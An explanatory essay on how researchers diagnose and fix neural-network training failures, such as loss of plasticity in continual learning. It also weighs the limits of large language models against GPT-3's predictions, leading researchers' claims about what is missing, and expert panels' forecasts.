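*Understanding the Difficulty of Training Deep Feedforward Neural Networks* suggested that training may be harder when layers stretch or shrink small changes in their input too much, and proposed starting weights to prevent this. In *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018) took this approach much further. By choosing the starting weights carefully, they trained convolutional networks with 10,000 layers without shortcuts or batch normalisation.

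Such networks could be trained, but they were not necessarily as accurate as residual ones. Zhang, Botev and Martens (2022), in *Deep Learning without Shortcuts*, found that accuracy still fell with depth under a closely related initialisation method. When they also adjusted the curve that each unit applies to its input, their deep networks came close to the accuracy of residual networks of the same size on ImageNet. Residual connections are therefore not necessary for training deep image networks or making them accurate. Their practical advantage is that adding x takes almost no computation and works without such careful preparation.

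### Networks that stop learning

Developers usually train a network once and then leave its parameters alone, or fine-tune it briefly. In continual learning, training never stops and the tasks change. Researchers have long known that a network may then forget earlier tasks (catastrophic forgetting). The network can also lose the ability to learn new tasks (loss of plasticity).

*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) tested continual learning on a sequence of thousands of ImageNet tasks, each of which was to tell two classes of pictures apart. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a network with no hidden layers achieved. The test did not require the network to remember earlier classes, so forgetting them can't explain the decline. The later pairs were no harder on average, and a new network could have learned them. The cause therefore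 had to be something earlier training had done to the network.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues published a longer version of this work in 2024, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They added a test in which an 18-layer residual network learned to recognise more and more classes of pictures. The network ended up less accurate than one trained from scratch on all the classes, so residual connections don't prevent loss of plasticity.

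Their explanation is that ordinary training benefits from small random starting weights, which give the units varied roles, and that this benefit gradually wears off. Over many tasks, the weights grew, the units' outputs became less varied, and more units stopped responding. A unit of the kind Le and colleagues used outputs 0 whenever its input is negative, and its slope there is also 0. If its input is negative on every example, training has no gradient to change its weights, so the unit may never recover.

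The repair, called continual backpropagation, keeps supplying new units. Along with ordinary training, the algorithm does the following:

1. It tracks how useful each hidden unit is through a running average of |h| × Σ_k |w_k|, where h is the unit's output and the w_k are the weights on its outgoing connections. If a unit outputs 0.5 and has outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4, the current value is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.
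2. At regular intervals, it replaces a very small share of the least useful units.
3. A replacement gets random incoming weights, as at the start of training, and outgoing weights of zero, so it doesn't disturb the network's current output.
4. The algorithm protects replacements for a set number of steps, because a unit with outgoing weights of zero would otherwise count as useless immediately.

With continual backpropagation, the networks kept their ability to learn over thousands of tasks. Here, too, a simpler method considerably reduced the loss of that ability. It shrank all the weights slightly and added small random changes to them, without measuring which units were useful.

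*Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) pursues a different explanation. It gives theoretical and experimental evidence that deep linear networks, whose units only add up weighted inputs, do not lose plasticity. They can't represent anything more complicated than a weighted sum of their inputs, however, so the paper looks for a compromise. It replaces the usual output of each unit with a pair, sin z and cos z, where z is the unit's weighted input. The slopes are cos z and −sin z, and

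cos² z + sin² z = 1,

so both can't be zero at once. At least one of the two always has a slope of 0.7 or more in absolute value. This also greatly improved continual learning, without replacing any units.

Both remedies work despite being so different, which suggests that researchers have not settled on a single cause. Inactive units, large weights and a lack of variety tend to appear together, and a remedy for one may also reduce the others. The diagnosis is therefore less precise than Hochreiter's, which followed from the network's equations.

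The problem also matters in reinforcement learning, because the data change whenever the policy does. The 2023 paper cites evidence that early learning can harm later learning in such systems. Loss of plasticity might be one reason OpenAI's Rerun agent, which started from scratch, surpassed the original OpenAI Five. However, the many changes during the original run could have held OpenAI Five back in other ways.

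The evidence from large language models is less direct, partly because developers train them in a few long stages instead of thousands of short tasks. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that a one-billion-parameter model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several benchmarks, after fine-tuning to follow instructions, than a version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They argue that the longer pretraining made the model more sensitive to changes in its parameters, so fine-tuning did more damage to the abilities it had gained in pretraining, which is closer to forgetting than to an inability to learn.

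Progress also stalled in ProRL, during long reinforcement learning on a language model. ProRL periodically reset the optimiser and updated the reference copy that limits how far the model may drift during training. Progress resumed without any new units, so a stall in a large model need not mean that the network has lost plasticity. Neither study put a language model through thousands of successive tasks, so they leave open whether large models would lose plasticity as Dohare and colleagues' networks did.

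### What a diagnosis adds to a low score

A low score alone would not have shown which part of these methods to change. In three of the four cases, the researchers could trace the failure to training rather than a lack of expressive power, because they knew the network was capable of a better result. One unit could store a bit, a 56-layer network could contain a 20-layer one, and a new network could learn the later tasks. In the translation case, nobody knew whether 1,000 numbers could hold all the important details of a long sentence, so the diagnosis remained a conjecture until Bahdanau and colleagues tested attention.

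The proposed causes also implied where a repair should help most. If the trouble comes from multiplying many factors, the gain should grow with the delay. If it comes from packing many words into one vector, the gain should grow with the length of the text, and if it comes from training many layers, with the depth of the network. The ImageNet error rates fit this last prediction closely, because shortcuts made no real difference at 18 layers and a large one at 34. A change that improved both networks equally would have been useful, but it would have given little evidence about why depth caused trouble.

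Each diagnosis left room for more than one fix. Hochreiter's analysis was still valuable because it ruled out larger weights and faster learning, and gave researchers the goal of keeping error signals from vanishing or exploding. The memory cell, slower time scales and careful initialisation can all help with that. He and colleagues found a fix for the problem with depth before anyone had explained it. They knew that training had trouble finding a solution at least as good as the shallower network's, so they built a network in which that solution was easy to find.

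## What researchers have inferred from limits, and how it turned out

The LSTM, attention and residual connections are well known because they worked. Researchers have also called for many ideas that the field turned out not to need, or that nobody has yet supplied, and these are easier to forget. Judging how well researchers can tell from a failure which idea is missing requires looking at both the successes and these other proposals. Paper counts, old lists of limitations and expert opinions each cover part of that record.

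### Counting papers on limitations

Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLLMs*, counted papers on the limitations of large language models. They selected the papers in stages:

1. They collected the titles and abstracts of 245,835 papers from January 2022 to March 2025. About 92% came from arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, and most of the rest from leading conferences.
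2. They kept the 64,110 papers that contained at least one of 90 keywords, such as "chain of thought" or "jailbreaking".
3. A language model rated each abstract from 0 (no mention of language models) to 5 (entirely about their limitations). This stage left 14,648 papers.
4. Two clustering programs sorted these papers by topic. One put each paper in a single group, while the other allowed several.

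To check the third stage, four people rated 445 papers by hand. Their agreement is given as Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is how often two raters agree and p_e is how often they would agree by chance. If they agreed on 66% of papers and chance alone would give 20%, κ would be about 0.57. That is the value the raters reached in the end, but in their first round it was only 0.27. Even specialists had trouble agreeing on what counts as discussing a limitation.

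Between 2022 and 2025, the share of papers about language models grew more than fivefold at the conferences, to almost 80%, and nearly eightfold on arXiv, to roughly 30%. Papers on their limitations grew more than 12-fold at the conferences and more than 28-fold on arXiv. Dividing 28 by 8 suggests that limitations became about 3.5 times as common a topic in arXiv papers on language models, and that the rest of the increase came from the growth of language model research. By early 2025, more than 30% of language model papers discussed limitations. Reasoning was the most studied limitation, followed by generalisation, hallucination, bias and security. The mix of topics stayed fairly stable at the conferences, while arXiv papers shifted towards security, alignment and hallucination.

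Kostikova and colleagues hope that tracking failures over time will help show whether researchers are dealing with them, but a count of papers is poor evidence of that. A limit may attract more papers because more people now depend on the models, or because someone has released a convenient benchmark. Reasoning remained the most studied limitation while models went from failing most of the school math problems in GSM8K to solving nearly all of them. A count can also fall while a limit persists, if researchers give up on it.

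The hand-rated sample suggests another reason for caution. Of the 277 abstracts that mentioned a limitation, 169 did so only briefly, for instance to justify a new method, and just 9 were entirely about limitations. Many of these brief mentions repeat a claim from earlier work, so they add to the count without adding evidence.

### Papers about older models

A paper may carefully document a failure in a model that nobody uses any more. Bowman took a random sample of ten papers on pretrained models from the analysis track of a 2021 language processing conference. None studied a model newer than summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, which came out in autumn 2018. The median lag was nearly three years. A similar check of another conference later that year gave a median of two years. Ten papers is a small sample, though, and if a quarter of all such papers had used newer models, a sample of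 ten would still contain none of them about 6% of the time.

A lag of this length can hide large improvements between models. BERT scored slightly below chance on the Winograd questions in SuperGLUE, on which DeBERTa later scored 96%. The two models have almost the same software interface, so researchers could have run most of their analyses on both. Bowman accepts that good analysis takes time and that older models make it easier to reproduce earlier findings. But someone who reviews the literature on a problem will find the successes of the newest systems alongside the failures of older ones, and may attribute both to the same technology.

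Later papers have also misapplied the limits they cite. Bowman found that a prize-winning 2020 paper used Jia and Liang's results with distracting sentences as evidence about "current deep learning systems", although Jia and Liang had tested systems that predated pretraining. Bender and Koller argued that a system trained only on text, with no link to anything outside it, cannot in principle learn meaning. A later paper treated this claim about every possible text-only system as a fault in existing ones, and cited it as the reason for a new regularisation technique, a way of constraining training. The technique still trained the model on text alone, so if the argument is right, it could not have helped.

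Bowman calls such exaggeration of limits underclaiming, and thinks it is harmful. Researchers may waste time on problems that no longer exist, and may lose influence over companies whose products discriminate against some users. A company that can see its system works well for its own purposes has little reason to trust a critic who says the system understands nothing, and may then ignore the same critic's accurate warning about bias. Governments and researchers who underestimate present systems will also prepare badly for more capable ones.

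He is just as clear that hype is a problem. He cites a well-known 2018 paper that claimed parity with human translators and, in his view, severely overstated what the system could do. He wants researchers to state which model failed and under what conditions, which would prevent both overstating and understating what systems can do.

### What became of GPT-3's limitations

One way to avoid relying on memorable examples is to use a list that researchers wrote before they knew the outcome. OpenAI's 2020 GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al.), is a good candidate because it discusses the model's weaknesses at length and suggests remedies for several. The table lists eight limitations from that discussion, which could be divided differently.

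| Limitation in 2020 | Suggested remedy | Situation in 2026 | Did the suggested remedy work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near chance on some tasks that compare two texts | A bidirectional model of similar size | Largely gone | Developers didn't need it |
| Repeats and contradicts itself in long texts | None specific | Much reduced | – |
| Weak on everyday physics | Images or other contact with the world | Simple questions are now easy | Probably not the main cause |
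| Learns only to predict text, with no sense of what matters | Human feedback, reinforcement learning | Developers routinely use both | Yes |
| Needs far more text than a person does | Contact with the world, better algorithms | Persists | No |
| Unclear whether examples in a prompt teach it anything new | None | Partly answered | – |
| Expensive to run | Distillation | Far cheaper for the same ability | In part |
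| Hard to interpret, unreliable confidence, biased | None | Persists | – |

The first row is the clearest case of a wrong diagnosis. GPT-3 did no better than chance on one of the tasks, Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Brown and colleagues suggested that GPT-3 might have trouble comparing two passages because it processes each word using only the words before it, and that a model that also used the words after it might do better. This was reasonable, since smaller bidirectional models such as BERT did well on such tasks after fine-tuning.

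Two years later, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Wei, Tay and colleagues, reported that Google's PaLM did better than chance. PaLM reads in one direction, like GPT-3, but used about eight times as much training compute. Its training data also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale, but it does show that the change of architecture wasn't needed to beat chance. A bidirectional model might still have succeeded sooner or with less compute.

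Brown and colleagues were right about the training objective. They warned that scaling up text prediction alone would probably run into limits, and proposed adding objectives learned from people, reinforcement learning and other kinds of data. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Developers later used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models.

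This success is less impressive as a forecast than it looks. Several of the GPT-3 authors, including Brown, had published an experiment on learning from human preferences the year before. They were partly describing their own plans, and they worked for a company that could carry them out. We also don't know whether pure text prediction would have hit a limit, because developers added the other training without waiting to find out. In his weekly commentary *AI #196* (November 2026), Zvi notes that OpenAI has published figures on how its pretraining perplexity has improved over time, so pretraining has apparently kept improving.

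The evidence on physics is weaker because the original observation was informal. Brown and colleagues noticed that GPT-3 struggled with questions such as whether cheese melts in the fridge, although it did well on one benchmark of physical common sense. Later models answered such questions before developers routinely trained models on images. But answering questions about the physical world does not show that text is enough for physical skill.

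The gap between how much text language models are trained on and how much language a child needs has grown. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, and in 2024 Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion, 50 times as many. Better algorithms have mostly let developers get more from a given amount of computation, and language models still need far more language than a child does.

Running costs fell partly because of distillation, as researchers had suggested. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 estimated that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 dropped more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Better chips also contributed, as did the discovery that smaller models trained on more text could match larger ones.

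Examples in prompts seem to help language models in more than one way. Min and colleagues found in 2022 that randomly labelling the examples barely hurt performance on many tasks, which suggests that the models were mainly recognising a task they already knew. A year later, Jerry Wei and colleagues reversed the labels, so that positive film reviews were marked negative. Large models followed the reversed labels much more than small ones did, so the large models had learned at least something from the prompt.

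Five limitations each came with a suggested remedy. One of the remedies worked and another partly worked. Two of the other limitations shrank mainly for other reasons, and the last remains. The same team made all five suggestions about one model, so the results are weak evidence about researchers in general. They do show that a team with full access to its own model could be right about a broad problem, the objective, and wrong about a narrow one that seemed easier to diagnose.

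### What leading researchers now say is missing

Six prominent researchers have each named something they think current language models lack. The table gives their statements from 2025 and early 2026. The last column contains suggestions for a fair test, which the researchers might not accept.

| Researcher | What is missing | Failure he cites | A result that would count against him |
|---|---|---|---|
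| Yann LeCun | A world model learned by observation | A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and no machine does | A word- or pixel-predicting model learns a new physical skill that quickly |
| Ilya Sutskever | Human-like generalisation | Models excel on hard tests but swap one bug for another in ordinary programming | Training on some fields makes a model quick to learn a very different one |
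| Richard Sutton | Goals and learning from experience | Models stop learning once training ends | A model with fixed parameters improves at a job over months as a person would |
| François Chollet | Building new programs from reusable parts | Low scores on new kinds of puzzle | A model without program search learns new games as cheaply as people, with no similar practice |
| Gary Marcus | Explicit symbols and rules | Errors in Tower of Hanoi, illegal chess moves | A neural network carries out long exact procedures without outside tools |
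| Demis Hassabis | Consistency, continual learning, long-term planning | Models win mathematics medals and make elementary mistakes | More training of the present kind removes the uneven results |

LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has the most developed alternative. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in a newsletter on AI, quotes him as saying, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." (LLMs are large language models.) His proposed design, called JEPA, doesn't predict the next word or the exact pixels of the next image. It turns both the present input x and the future one y into short summaries with an encoder E, and trains a predictor P to get from one to the other, by minimising

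‖P(E(x)) − E(y)‖².

A video model trained this way doesn't have to predict how every leaf on a tree will move, because the encoder can omit that detail. But the encoder could also reduce the loss to zero by giving every input the same summary, so the designers have to add something that prevents this. When told to, a robot using V-JEPA 2, one version of the design, moved objects it had never seen. That is encouraging evidence that the method works, but it doesn't show that other methods can't do the same.

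The comparison with driving is also less direct than it seems. Transformer points out that Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation, while the article's author passed her test after 50 supervised hours. But a teenager has already spent some 16 years learning how objects move. LeCun would agree, since he wants machines to have that kind of world model. Machines' need for so much more practice therefore shows that they lack something people have before their first lesson, but it doesn't show whether they need a JEPA to get it.

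Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel in a November 2025 interview that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who becomes excellent at competitive programming by practising for 10,000 hours, but has a worse career than a more gifted student who did well after 100. He described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and said that the field was returning to research. He did not say publicly what principle he thought was missing, so his position is hard to test. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than people in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, which is some evidence against his view, though its training may have included similar games.

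People often cite Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* in support of scaling. It argues that general methods that make use of more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. But in a September 2025 interview with Patel, he suggested that language models might be among the methods that get beaten, because they depend on what people have written. In his account, they learn what a person would say rather than what will happen. Reasoning models weaken this objection because they learn from the results of their own attempts, though mainly during training and on tasks that a program can check. The 2024 paper on loss of plasticity, which Sutton co-wrote, gives some experimental support to his concern about continual learning.

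Marcus, a cognitive scientist, treated Apple's puzzle results in June 2025 as strong support for his view that neural networks need to work with symbolic programs. A month later he argued that newer models' use of code interpreters had vindicated him. Both points are defensible, but together they make his prediction difficult to refute, because a model's failure without tools and its success with them would both support it. Chollet's account of reasoning models as a kind of program search in words has the same weakness. The two views would be easier to test if Marcus and Chollet specified beforehand which systems count as symbolic.

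Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, takes a position between these critics and those who expect present methods to suffice. He has said that general intelligence may need one or two more breakthroughs, but also that scaled-up versions of present systems will be at least a key part of it and might be all of it. He complains that present systems are uneven, and The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) gives an example: models now beat human baselines on PhD-level science questions, yet a leading model read analogue clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time. A clock face shows 720 different times to the minute, so a random guess would almost never be right. The model can evidently read clocks, but unreliably, and extra training pictures might be enough to fix that.

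### The case for extending current methods

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Patel in February 2026 that he still believed a hypothesis he had written down in 2017. It holds that progress depends mainly on computation, the quantity and breadth of data, the length of training, and an objective that keeps giving returns as it scales up, and much less on clever techniques. In his view, reinforcement learning now improves steadily with computation, as pretraining did. He also expects it to generalise as it is trained on a wider range of tasks. Early language models trained on narrow collections of text generalised poorly, and training on a broad sample of the web fixed that. Reinforcement learning has so far covered a narrow range of tasks, and developers are widening it.

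On continual learning, he thinks a model may not need to change its parameters during a job if it can read everything relevant in its context. A new employee takes months to learn how a company works, but a model could read the company's documents in minutes. This would directly answer Sutton if it worked as well as human learning. It may work better for written knowledge than for skills learned through practice.

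Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, made a narrower claim in May 2025. He said that existing algorithms could automate most office work even if nobody found a better one, provided that developers collected enough data about each kind of job. He and Sutton could both be right. A system that learned from experience wouldn't need developers to collect data on every job, but a company that uses a model to do its accounts may not care how many examples the model required.

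Researchers have been wrong before about what a limit required, which supports this side. OpenAI expected Dota 2 to require new ideas but found that it needed scale, and the Word in Context benchmark turned out not to require a bidirectional model. Transformer reports little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, and says language models could reach general intelligence before the alternatives are ready. Critics reply that a trend can continue for years without producing the abilities they have in mind, as the growing need for training text illustrates.

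A recent result shows how hard it is to settle the matter. Zvi reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. If this account holds up, it is very strong evidence against the view that such systems can only recombine what people have already written. But Marcus could point out that Lean is a symbolic system, and Sutton could point out that mathematics is unusual because every attempt can be checked perfectly. LeCun's argument concerns physical skills, which the proof doesn't test.

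Amodei's position also needs results that would count against it. One would be reinforcement learning that covered many more kinds of task without improving performance on any others. Another would be pretraining loss that clearly levelled off well above what the unpredictability of the text itself would explain. The word "extended" also needs a definition. More computation, data and training tasks are extensions, but a new procedure for updating a model's parameters while it works would be a conceptual advance, even if the model were still a transformer. Without that distinction, Amodei and Hassabis could each count the same successful invention as support for their own position.

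All of these researchers have a financial stake in the question. LeCun, Sutskever and Chollet have started companies based on their own diagnoses, and Amodei and Douglas work for a company that depends on present methods continuing to improve.

### Panels of experts

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) presented the work of a panel of 75 experts, which reduces the influence of any one person's interests. The experts disagreed about whether more scaling would be enough or new breakthroughs were necessary. Some thought a slowdown was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely.

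The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that developments since January 2025 had largely continued the earlier rapid trend, so the experts who expected a slowdown had been wrong so far. This only partly supports those who thought scaling would suffice, because many developers had also begun to use much more computation when models answer, which depends on models trained to use it.

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), based at Stanford, asks a new panel to assess the field every five years. Its third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, appeared on 10 November 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, describes a panel of 12, chaired by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford. Its members think further progress will come from better algorithms, longer reasoning and smaller models.

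*AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the panel's main conclusions, including that scaling is running into constraints on data and compute. These are limits on supply, although the headline makes them sound like a failure of the method. A shortage of good text would stop progress even if a model could have learned much more from additional good text. A method that learns from less data would be one remedy, but generating new data or finding cheaper chips might also help. The panel's conclusion is therefore compatible with both Amodei's position and Sutton's.

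The panel also says that few people predicted, even five years ago, where AI would be today, and that another five years at this pace should bring just as many surprises. That is a good reason to give its own view of the next phase only moderate weight.

### Why famous cases do not give a success rate

Nobody can calculate how often claims that "the field needs A" turn out to be right, because there is no complete record of them. People remember the claims that suit the story they are telling.

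Suppose that a share r of all claims is right, and that people remember a share a of the right ones and b of the wrong ones. Among the remembered claims, the share that is right is

r × a / [r × a + (1 − r) × b].

Suppose that 20 of 200 claims turned out to be right. A textbook on successful inventions mentions 16 of the right claims and 18 of the wrong ones, so 47% of its examples are right. A sceptic who collects failed predictions about what machines can't do mentions 2 of the right claims and 72 of the wrong ones, so 3% of the sceptic's examples are right. Both report only true facts, but the figure for all 200 claims is 10%.

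Even with a complete list of claims, it would be hard to judge which ones came true. Some claims, like those about Word in Context, name a specific remedy, while others name something as broad as "reasoning". Many have no deadline, so an unsolved problem can be counted either as a success for the sceptic or as a case still open. Researchers can also make their own claims come true by working on the remedy, as OpenAI did with human feedback, while rival ideas without funding never get tested.

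Grading predictions in public helps if people look at all of them. In *The State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich (2026) introduces a yearly report that makes predictions and later grades them. He lists three past predictions that came true: Nvidia would fail to buy the chip designer Arm, transformers would achieve leading results beyond language, and an open-source model would surpass OpenAI's o1. These examples alone don't show how many other predictions failed.

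AI100 has a different advantage. Each panel answers the same 12 standing questions and compares its answers with the previous panel's, so it can't quietly drop a subject its predecessor got wrong. But the panels are five years apart, which is a long time in this field, and their questions about AI and society are too broad to test a claim about a particular architecture.

A register of predicted limits would have to record the exact method, the task, the test conditions, the proposed remedy and a date. The inverse scaling contest came close to this by accident, because its winning tasks formed a fixed list and Wei, Kim and colleagues retested all of them. Four of the 11 tasks still showed inverse scaling, and nobody could distort that rate by leaving out unfavourable cases afterwards. However, the rate covers only one kind of failure, in tasks that contestants had chosen to compete for a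 prize, and a single step up in scale.
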